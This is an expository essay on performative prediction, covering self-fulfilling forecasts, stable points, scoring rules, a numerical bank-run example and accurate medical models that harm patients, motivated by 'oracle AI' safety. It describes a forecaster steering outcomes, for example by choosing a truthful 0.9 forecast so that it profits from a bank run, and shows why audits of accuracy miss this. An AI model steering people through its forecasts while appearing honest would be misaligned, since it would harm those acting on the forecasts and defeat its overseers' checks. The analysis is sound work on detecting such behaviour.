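# Why accuracy at a performatively stable point is weak evidence of a benign objective

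## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is performative when publishing or using it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, an election poll can influence voters, and a price forecast can influence traders. The forecast then helps cause the outcome that people later use to check its accuracy.

A forecaster in this position can reach a performatively stable point, where its forecasts fit the world they helped to produce. The forecasts will then agree well with the outcomes, but this is weak evidence that the forecaster has a benign objective, meaning roughly that it aims only to inform. Several different forecasts may each come true once published, and a match with the outcome does not show why the forecaster gave one rather than another. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, take up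 the problem because of "oracle AI", a proposed design for a system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own. Such a system might be safer than one that acts, but it still has effects because people act on its forecasts.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The classic illustration is a bank that fails because people expect it to. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described the fictitious Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 and holds much of its money in liquid form. When depositors hear a rumour that the bank is insolvent, they queue to withdraw their savings. The queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can alter. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a description of a situation that is false at first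 but prompts behaviour that makes it true.

Merton also saw that such a prophecy makes the evidence misleading, and he called the result a "reign of error". Whoever spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the beginning, although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightened the definition. He requires the initial belief to be false *or arbitrary*, because it is often hard to say what the "real" state of affairs was before anyone formed a belief about it. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. He also requires that at least some of the people involved get the causal order wrong and think their belief merely reflected an existing fact. This mistake is natural in a bank run, since some banks do fail because they were already insolvent, and a depositor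 in the queue has little way of telling whether this bank is one of them.

The pattern also occurs in routine decisions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lender whose model rates an applicant as a high risk. The lender charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A forecast can also change behaviour in a way that makes it fail, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey *Performative Prediction* uses traffic as its example. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. This looks like the worse case for a forecaster, because drivers' reactions seem to spoil any forecast the service announces.

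### Whether a published forecast can still come true

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Two replies appeared in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections in which a published poll draws voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which have no influence, from public ones, which may have a great deal, and asked when a public prediction could still turn out right.

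Let p be the published forecast of the chance of some event, and let the response function f(p) be the true chance of the event once p has been published. The forecast is correct when f(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point of f. The 1954 result is that f has at least one fixed point whenever it is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the chance jump.

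For a single forecast, a drawing can show that some forecast equals the chance it produces. The forecast p runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom of a square, and the resulting chance f(p) runs from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and chance are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of f starts on the left edge at height f(0) and ends on the right edge at height f(1). If f is continuous, so that its graph can be drawn without lifting the pencil, the graph must touch the diagonal. This follows from the intermediate value theorem, since f(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1, and so equals zero for some p from 0 to 1. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

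The argument also applies to self-defeating forecasts. Suppose the chance of a jam on a road is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the chance the navigation service announces. Announcing 10% makes the chance 82%, and announcing 90% makes it 18%. Announcing 50% makes it 50%, so that forecast is correct. Grunberg (1986) returned to the point three decades later in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, arguing that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

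However, a correct forecast may not exist if the outcome's probability jumps as the forecast changes. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives an example where the true chance is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so every forecast is off by 0.01. Such jumps are realistic. School counsellors, for example, may give extra attention to every pupil whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold. Perdomo's solution is to randomise. If a forecaster gives 0.5 half the time and a slightly higher number the other half, the average forecast equals the average outcome, even though each forecast is still off by 0.01.

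Economists have found other limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Even when a correct prediction exists, it may be impossible to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to compute the correct prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, a forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the prediction. The correct prediction therefore changes when the forecaster's credibility changes.

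The theorem also does not determine how many correct forecasts there are. If the curve crosses the diagonal once, a forecaster who wants to be right can publish only one forecast. If it crosses three times, any of three forecasts would come true if published, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

### The same ideas for a whole model

Perdomo and colleagues extended the question to machine learning, where a model makes a separate forecast for each person or case. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that would result from deploying that model. It extends the response function from a single probability to a full distribution of data. The framework assumes that the same model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed, and it sets aside every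 other reason the data might change.

A loss function measures how badly a model does on one data point. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from the distribution D.

- The performative risk of a model is PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). This is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces.
- A model θ* is performatively stable if Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ. No other model fits the data that θ* produces any better.
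- A model θ° is a performative optimum if Risk(θ°, D(θ°)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ. No other model would do better on the data that it would itself produce.

Stability is weaker than optimality in that it compares θ* with its rivals only on data that θ* shaped, whereas optimality judges each rival on the data that would follow from using that rival. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the data collected there counts against the model, even if another model would have a much smaller loss on the data its own deployment would produce. Stability is easy to check by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does better. No such check exists for optimality, because current data generally don't show what would happen under a model that nobody has deployed. Stable points are also where a model naturally settles under retraining, the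 common practice of repeatedly refitting a model to the data produced while its last version was in use.

### Scoring rules and calibration

A forecast of a single event is a probability, and judging it takes a scoring rule, which turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Some authors use scores, where higher is better, and others use losses, where lower is better; changing the sign converts one into the other. The Brier loss is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is q, the expected Brier loss of the forecast p is

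q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The remainder, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and largest, at 0.25, when the chance is even.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true chance is the one forecast with the best expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is q and wants the best expected score will therefore report q. Log loss, like the Brier loss, is strictly proper. For a forecast p, it equals −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier loss, which never exceeds 1, while log loss grows without limit as the probability given to something that then occurs approaches zero. Developers train large language models with a form of log loss.

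Calibration is a different standard. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, one who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier loss of 0.21. One who always knows whether it will rain is also perfectly calibrated and has a loss of zero.

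The usual case for strictly proper scores assumes that q stays put while the forecaster chooses p. If the forecast has influence, q becomes f(p) and moves with it. Stability puts the old assumption back in a limited form, because it holds the distribution at whatever the deployed forecast produced. That is why, for probability forecasts under a strictly proper score, stable points and fixed points are the same thing:

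1. If p* is stable, then p = p* minimises the expected loss when the chance is held at f(p*). Only p = f(p*) does that, so p* = f(p*).
2. If p* = f(p*), then p* is that minimiser, so it is stable.

The performative optimum can differ from the stable forecast. For the Brier loss, the performative risk is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), and the choice of p affects both terms. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. With one choice of numbers in their example, the chance of heads is f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. The only stable forecast is 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.1875. The performative optimum is about 0.833, with a lower expected loss of about 0.1833, although the true chance of heads is then only about 0.767. Exaggerating the forecast makes it slightly less accurate but also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the expected loss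 by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

### A bank run with three stable points

Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Merton's story with numbers in it. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when they decide whether to take their money out. If the newspaper publishes the forecast p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

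The formula has fixed points at p = 0.1, p = 0.6 and p = 0.9. At each of these, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and f(p) = p. At any other value of p, no bracket is zero, and the chance of a run differs from the forecast in the newspaper.

| Published forecast p | Chance of a run f(p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 |
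| 1 | 0.946 |

A more alarming forecast makes a run more likely, except for a negligible dip of about a hundredth of a percentage point for forecasts below 0.007. The forecast strongly influences the outcome but doesn't fully determine it. The chance of a run is 8.1% if the newspaper rules one out and 94.6% if it declares one certain.

Every row of the table describes the same bank, with the same assets and depositors. The newspaper could publish either 10% or 90% and be equally right. In Biggs's terms, the forecast is arbitrary but not false. Which fixed point retraining reaches and how well each one scores are separate questions.

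### Truthful reports and steering

A report is truthful if it equals what the forecaster believes, given that the report is published. For a forecaster who knows f, the only truthful reports on the bank are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues adopt fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on them when making decisions. If nothing limits the distance between p and f(p), a reader can conclude nothing from the published number.

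This standard concerns the relation between the report and the belief. It does not concern the reason for choosing that report. Steering means choosing a forecast for its effect on outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it by supposing that a model φ produced the current data and that a developer replaces it with θ. The performative risk of the new model splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

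The developer can lower Risk(θ, D(φ)) by fitting the existing data better, which is ordinary learning. The bracketed term falls when the new model shifts the data towards a distribution on which the model has less loss, which is steering. The formula describes steering to reduce loss, but a forecaster could equally steer towards profit, public calm or anything else its forecasts can influence.

A forecaster is honest, in a stricter sense than Oesterheld and colleagues use, if it reports truthfully and does not choose among truthful reports for their effects. They recognise this distinction, writing that a very capable forecasting system would ideally not consider how to influence the world at all, but that failing this, it should at least choose good fixed points over bad ones. They also consider an incentive to bring about particular fixed points undesirable, even in a forecaster that is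 otherwise roughly accurate.

So a truthful report can still steer the outcome. Suppose the newspaper's forecaster has bet against the bank's shares. It works out that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published, and it publishes 0.9 because it would profit from a run. Once the forecast is published, the forecaster sincerely and correctly believes that a run is 90% likely. A forecaster that published 0.1 to protect the depositors would also be steering, with a better motive, and its report would be just as truthful. A third forecaster might inherit the figure of 0.9 from an earlier edition, find that it matches how often runs have followed, and print it again without considering its effects. That is honest forecasting, but its readers would see the same number as the first forecaster's readers, and runs would follow just as often.

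## Why a forecaster scores well on the world its forecasts made

Suppose the newspaper has printed a forecast of 0.9 for many banks like the one in the example, and runs have followed in nine cases out of ten. To check whether another forecast would have done better, an auditor calculates the expected Brier loss of each alternative on the recorded outcomes. The printed forecast has a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.73 for a forecast of 0.1. The forecast of 0.1 looks about eight times worse than the printed one, but it would also have had a loss of 0.09 if the newspaper had printed it.

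The auditor's arithmetic is correct. But the newspaper printed 0.9 for every bank in the records, so there is no evidence in them of what depositors would have done after reading 0.1. Adding more banks of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 90% rate more precise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, and this is an example.

An audit like this can still detect a forecast that is not stable. If the newspaper printed 0.3, runs would follow in 24.6% of cases, and a few hundred cases would be enough to suggest that the forecast was too high.

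### Learning and steering in the bank example

The split of performative risk into learning and steering also counts the loss on the data that a new forecast will produce, which the auditor's records leave out. Suppose the newspaper has been printing 0.1, so that the chance of a run is 10%. If it considers switching to 0.9, the loss on current data is

(0.9 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.73.

Once the newspaper prints 0.9, the chance of a run becomes 90% and the loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The steering term is the difference, 0.09 − 0.73 = −0.64.

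| New forecast | Loss on current data | Loss on the data it produces | Steering term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.09 | −0.64 |

A forecast of 0.9 describes the bank's current situation very badly, and the newspaper has discovered nothing about the bank that would justify it. The forecast ends up with a low loss only because depositors change their behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same distinction for a digital platform, which can lower its loss by learning what its customers like or by pushing their consumption towards something easier to predict.

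The size of the steering term depends on the starting point. If the newspaper has already been printing 0.9, that forecast produced the current data, so its steering term is zero. An auditor who arrives after the switch and has no earlier records will therefore calculate that there is no steering. The term also measures an effect regardless of motive. A misprint that turned 0.1 into 0.9 would have the same steering term, −0.64, as a change the forecaster had planned.

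### How little it takes to match the outcomes

In the bank example, the chance of a run ends up within about 8 percentage points of whatever probability the newspaper prints. Even a forecast drawn uniformly at random would miss the resulting chance by less than 3 points on average. If depositors ignored the newspaper and the chance of a run stayed at 10%, the same random forecasts would miss by 41 points on average. Accuracy is good evidence of knowledge in that case, but much weaker evidence when depositors' reactions pull the outcome towards the forecast.

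This depends on the shape of the bank's response function, and accuracy is harder to achieve under other response functions. However, Perdomo proved that a forecaster can learn to match outcomes under almost any response, including self-defeating ones. His standard of accuracy is stricter than calibration and uses a collection of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p, and a forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. For example, a test could pick out pupils at one school whose forecasts are near 30%, and the forecaster would pass if about 30% of them succeeded.

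The theorem assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that forecasts affect people's outcomes but not their features. It does not require knowing how people respond, and the response may jump suddenly as the forecast changes. It does require many rounds of making forecasts and observing the outcomes. For each new case, the final forecaster applies a prediction rule picked at random from the earlier rounds.

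One of the methods that achieves this, called K29, comes from work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in 2005. It works as follows:

1. For each forecast p that it could give in the present case, the method adds up its past errors, y − p, with more weight on errors from similar cases and similar forecasts. A positive total means that such forecasts have been too low.
2. If the total is zero or positive even at p = 1, the method forecasts 1. If it is zero or negative even at p = 0, the method forecasts 0.
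3. Otherwise, it searches for a forecast at which the total is zero, and gives that.

This procedure only balances past errors. It has no model of how depositors or pupils react, and no step that favors one outcome over another. The guarantee requires a lot of data. For 100 tests and a million rounds, Perdomo's bound on the average error is about 0.02, with 95% confidence. For ten thousand rounds it is about 0.21, which is too loose to be much use, although actual errors may be smaller.

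Perdomo also showed that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a forecaster that passes a suitable collection of tests is approximately performatively stable. He points out that someone who saw only the data might conclude that the forecaster had no influence on the outcomes and simply predicted them very well.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) extended the result to models that change people's features as well as their outcomes. They considered online algorithms, which update a model after each new piece of data. The regret of such an algorithm after T rounds is the total loss of the models it used, minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many ordinary training methods, including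 gradient descent and refitting to all past data, have sublinear regret for suitable losses.

Their theorem requires a deterministic algorithm with sublinear regret and a bounded loss, but makes no assumption about the distribution map. It applies to the mixture formed by choosing uniformly at random among all the models the algorithm produced over T rounds. On the data it produces, this mixture has an expected loss at most Regret/T higher than that of any single alternative model. For convex losses, the excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

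The proof relies on regret guarantees holding even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing that round's data. People who react to a published forecast can't hurt the algorithm more than such an opponent could. The rest of the proof shows that the difference between sampled and expected losses averages out to zero.

"Convergence to stability" is weaker here than it sounds, because it applies to the mixture of models, and no individual model has to be stable. In one of Farina and Perdomo's examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. No single forecast is stable, and refitting to only the latest outcome makes the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the forecaster starts at 0 and refits to its whole history instead, its next forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and they approach 1/2. The mixture of these forecasts becomes stable,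 since half the outcomes are 1 and no fixed number fits them better than 1/2. But each late forecast still misses its outcome by about 0.5, even though the forecast itself determined that outcome.

In their original paper on performative prediction, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the model's influence on the data is weak enough. The theorem cannot apply to the bank, which has three stable forecasts. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues that, when the influence is stronger, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. Allowing a mixture of models avoids this difficulty.

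These results make stability weak evidence about a forecaster's aims. If an auditor finds that no alternative fits the data better, repeated updating with a standard algorithm can fully explain it. In all of these theorems, the alternatives are scored on data that the deployed models produced, so low regret does not mean that the forecaster did well compared with what would have happened if people had seen different forecasts.

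### Stable forecasts can have a high loss

A stable point can have a much higher performative risk than the optimum. In the bank example, 0.6 and 0.1 are both stable, but the loss is 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at 0.1. The gap is larger in Perdomo's example, where the response function jumps at 0.5 so that every forecast is off by 0.01. His randomised forecaster can pass every continuous test to within any chosen margin, but its loss is about 0.25, almost the highest possible in this problem. A forecaster that always predicted 0 would be slightly wrong, since the true chance would be 1%, but its loss would be only 0.01.

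Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which the only stable model is also the worst possible one. In its simplest version, the model is a single number θ, and deploying it makes every data point equal to z = εθ. The constant ε measures how strongly the model influences the data. The loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ²,

where β and γ are positive constants. This loss can be negative, but only the differences between losses matter.

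If z is held fixed, the loss is lowest at θ = βz/γ. A stable model must be the best fit to its own data, where z = εθ, so θ = (βε/γ)θ. Unless βε = γ, the only solution is θ = 0. Substituting z = εθ into the loss gives the performative risk, (γ/2 − εβ)θ². When ε is greater than γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so the risk is highest at the stable point, θ = 0, and falls as θ moves away in either direction.

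For instance, let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is 0 at the stable point and −25 at either end of the range. Suppose a developer starts at the optimal θ = 10 and retrains. The data are at z = 7.5, so the best fit is θ = 7.5. Its loss on the current data is −28.1, which looks like an improvement on −25. After deployment, the data move to z = 5.625 and the loss rises to −14.1. In the split, the learning term is −28.1 and the steering term is +14.1. Each further round of retraining also looks like an improvement before deployment but raises the loss afterwards, as θ shrinks towards zero. The gap between the final loss and the optimal loss grows without limit as the range of θ widens.

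Retraining is guaranteed to converge in this example, since ε is below γ/β. Miller and colleagues conclude that convergence does not protect against high risk, because whenever the influence ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining reliably leads to the model with the highest risk.

However, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that stable points and optima lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and changes slowly with the data. How close depends on the constants. In the example above, their bound puts the stable point within 15 of the optimum, which is uninformative because no model in the range is more than 10 from the stable point. Such examples are worst cases that the researchers built to prove a point, and they do not show how often stable models do badly in practice. Farina and Perdomo say it is an open question which natural conditions would make stable models optimal as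 well.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Even the lowest possible loss would not show that people are better off. The bank forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss, but printing 0.9 leads to nine times as many runs. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in medicine, where doctors use predictions to decide whom to treat.

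Their main example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. The centre then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival, reasoning that they have the most to gain in return for the side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because their tumours are more dangerous, but those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore treats the patients who do not benefit and withholds treatment from those who would.

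A common measure of such a model is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a survival model, it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. This measures discrimination, or how well the model separates the two groups. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that cannot separate them and 1 for one that separates them perfectly.

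Suppose a centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 of whom survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. It has another 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it. A model that fits the old records predicts 60% survival for the slow-growing group and 40% for the fast-growing group, and the centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

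| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | The model guides treatment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Prediction for fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average Brier loss | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

When a model gives only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of two shares, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper. Here these are the share of survivors who come from the group with the better prediction and the share of deaths that come from the other group. At first, both shares are 60 out of 100. Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC is (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71. Twenty more patients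 die within six months, yet both measures of accuracy improve. The model is stable after one round of retraining, because it predicts 20% survival for the fast-growing group, the centre withholds radiotherapy from them, and 20% of them survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a result for a setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before deployment, either every patient or no patient received the treatment. After deployment, only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold receive it, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never lowers the chance of the outcome in either group defined by the feature, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. If the treatment lowers that chance in both groups, the AUC must fall. Both results hold regardless of how well the model discriminated before deployment.

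The new policy always favours the group with the higher predicted survival. If everyone used to receive a helpful treatment, the group with the lower prediction loses it and does worse. If no one used to receive it, the group with the higher prediction gains it and does better. The gap between the groups widens in both cases, so the AUC rises. For a survival model, a higher AUC is a sign of harm if everyone used to receive the treatment and a sign of benefit if no one did. The reverse is true for a model that predicts something bad, such as a heart attack, and directs treatment to patients at high risk.

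The researchers also ran simulations in which the treatment was beneficial on average. Even without extreme treatment effects, some policies caused harm while the AUC stayed the same or rose, in some cases by more than 0.1. The researchers used no patient records, so they showed that such harm is possible but not how common it is. They name a practice similar to their example, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome. They also note that US and European medical regulators recommend monitoring models after deployment but focus on predictive performance.

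### What calibration shows before and after deployment

In the radiotherapy example, the problem shows up in the model's calibration but not in its AUC. Once the model guides treatment, it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, the treatment policy did not change or the treatment has no effect. If the predictions matched each group's outcomes before deployment and still match them afterwards, the outcomes did not change. They conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment.

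This warning does not show whether the change was good or bad, since a model that saved lives would lose its calibration too. The warning also disappears with retraining. The theorem covers a single deployment of one fixed model, whereas a stable model only has to fit the data it produces. After the medical centre retrains its model, the predictions are calibrated again, and only a comparison with the old records would show that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours used to survive.

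*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how retraining can make the harm worse. Its hypothetical hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO from them and they die. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, its prediction falls to 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital's data will not show that these patients could now benefit.

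Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite problem. Suppose a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors prevent this with fluids and drugs. In the records, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The model looks less accurate the more successful the doctors are, so a hospital that judged it by accuracy alone might stop using it.

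A prediction that doesn't change the outcome can still prevent people from learning. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that transform the outcome from "operative" ones, which affect only how the outcome comes about. For example, doctors might withdraw treatment from a patient because of a poor prognosis when the patient would have died anyway. The prediction did not harm that patient, but the death still seems to confirm the prediction, and no one finds out what treatment would have achieved.

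*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests, as a partial remedy, giving less statistical weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from and requires knowing which outcomes those were. The most informative records would be of patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction, but a hospital that strictly follows its model will have none. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead recommend trials that randomly choose which caregivers receive the predictions, then compare patient outcomes between caregivers who received them and those who did not.

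## When several forecasts would each come true

If there is more than one stable point, an accurate forecaster could have been just as accurate with a different forecast. For a single event, the number of stable points depends on the slope of the response function, which is how much the true chance changes when the published forecast rises by one percentage point.

Suppose two different forecasts, a and b, would both come true. Then f(a) = a and f(b) = b, so between them the true chance rises by exactly as much as the forecast, and the response function f has an average slope of 1. Several stable points therefore require a range of forecasts in which each extra point raises the true chance by at least one point. A self-defeating forecast can have only one stable point, because its response function slopes downwards.

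### The uniqueness theorem

For whole models, the convergence theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues makes precise how weak the influence must be, using three constants:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the model. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another.
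- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature. The slope of the loss grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best model.
- The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. It changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. To see why, let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data D(θ), and take two models θ and θ′ a distance d apart.

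1. The distributions D(θ) and D(θ′) are at most εd apart.
2. At any given model, the slope of the expected loss therefore differs by at most βεd between the two distributions.
3. On D(θ′), the slope is zero at G(θ′), because that model has the lowest loss. On D(θ), the slope at the same model is at most βεd.
4. Strong convexity then puts G(θ′) within βεd/γ of G(θ), the model with the lowest loss on D(θ).

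Each round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, the distance always shrinks. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so the distance between two stable models could not shrink, and there can be only one. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this model exists and that repeated retraining converges to it.

For squared loss on a single probability, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold γ/β is 1. The sensitivity is the steepest slope of f, upwards or downwards, so the condition is that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1. The traffic forecast with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p meets this condition. If the navigation service starts by announcing a 10% chance of a jam, retraining moves the forecast to 82%, then 24.4%, then 70.5%, and its distance from the stable forecast of 50% shrinks by a fifth each time.

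Retraining may not converge even when only one forecast is stable. If f(p) = 1 − p, the only stable forecast is 0.5, but retraining from 0.1 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed that retraining may not converge if any one of their three conditions does not hold. Their convergence proof for finite samples requires forecasts to influence outcomes even less, with ε below half of γ/β.

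### Where retraining ends in the bank example

The bank's response function is too steep for the theorem. Its slope is

f′(p) = −0.035 + 4.8p − 4.5p²,

which is above 1 for forecasts between 0.3 and about 0.77, and reaches 1.245 near 0.53. At the stable forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the slopes are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64.

Near a stable forecast, each round of retraining multiplies a small deviation by roughly the slope. A deviation from 0.1 shrinks by about 60% per round, and one from 0.9 by about 36%. A deviation from 0.6 grows by about 22%, so retraining moves away from 0.6 unless it starts exactly there.

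For forecasts between 0.1 and 0.6, the chance of a run is lower than the forecast but never below 0.1, so the retrained forecasts fall towards 0.1. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the chance is higher than the forecast but never above 0.9, so they rise towards 0.9. Forecasts below 0.1 rise to 0.1, and forecasts above 0.9 fall to 0.9. The basin of attraction of 0.1 is therefore all starting forecasts below 0.6, and the basin of 0.9 is all those above 0.6.

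| Starting forecast | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.317 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| 0.59 | 0.572 | 0.519 | 0.135 |
| 0.61 | 0.627 | 0.670 | 0.858 |
| 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.880 | 0.900 |

Two newspapers that start with forecasts of 59% and 61% would look almost the same at first, and both would be correcting their forecasts to match the latest data. After 24 rounds, one would print 10% and the other 89%.

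These figures assume that the newspaper measures the chance of a run exactly. If it used 100 banks per round and started at 0.6, the observed rate would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, enough to start the forecast drifting up or down. At 0.1 the typical error is only 3 points, so chance alone would almost never carry the forecast past 0.6. But if the newspaper misprinted a forecast above 0.6 just once and then retrained on the outcomes, its next forecast could also be above 0.6.

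### Equal scores for very different outcomes

| Stable forecast | Runs per 1,000 banks | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 0.09 | 0.325 |

All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie under any scoring rule that treats a run and no run symmetrically. A forecaster with another goal could choose between those two without losing any accuracy.

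A better score can also go with a worse outcome. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.09 but adds 300 runs per 1,000 banks. (A forecaster that simply minimised its expected loss might publish none of the three.)

Forecasts that are not stable also come within about 8 percentage points of the chance they produce, and for forecasts above 0.1 the gap is at most 5.4 points. Refitting to the current data lowers the Brier loss on those data by the square of the gap, so the apparent improvement is at most 0.0066. An auditor who checks, as usual, whether another forecast would fit the records better will therefore find little improvement, whatever the newspaper forecasts.

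### Strong influence when the response is a straight line

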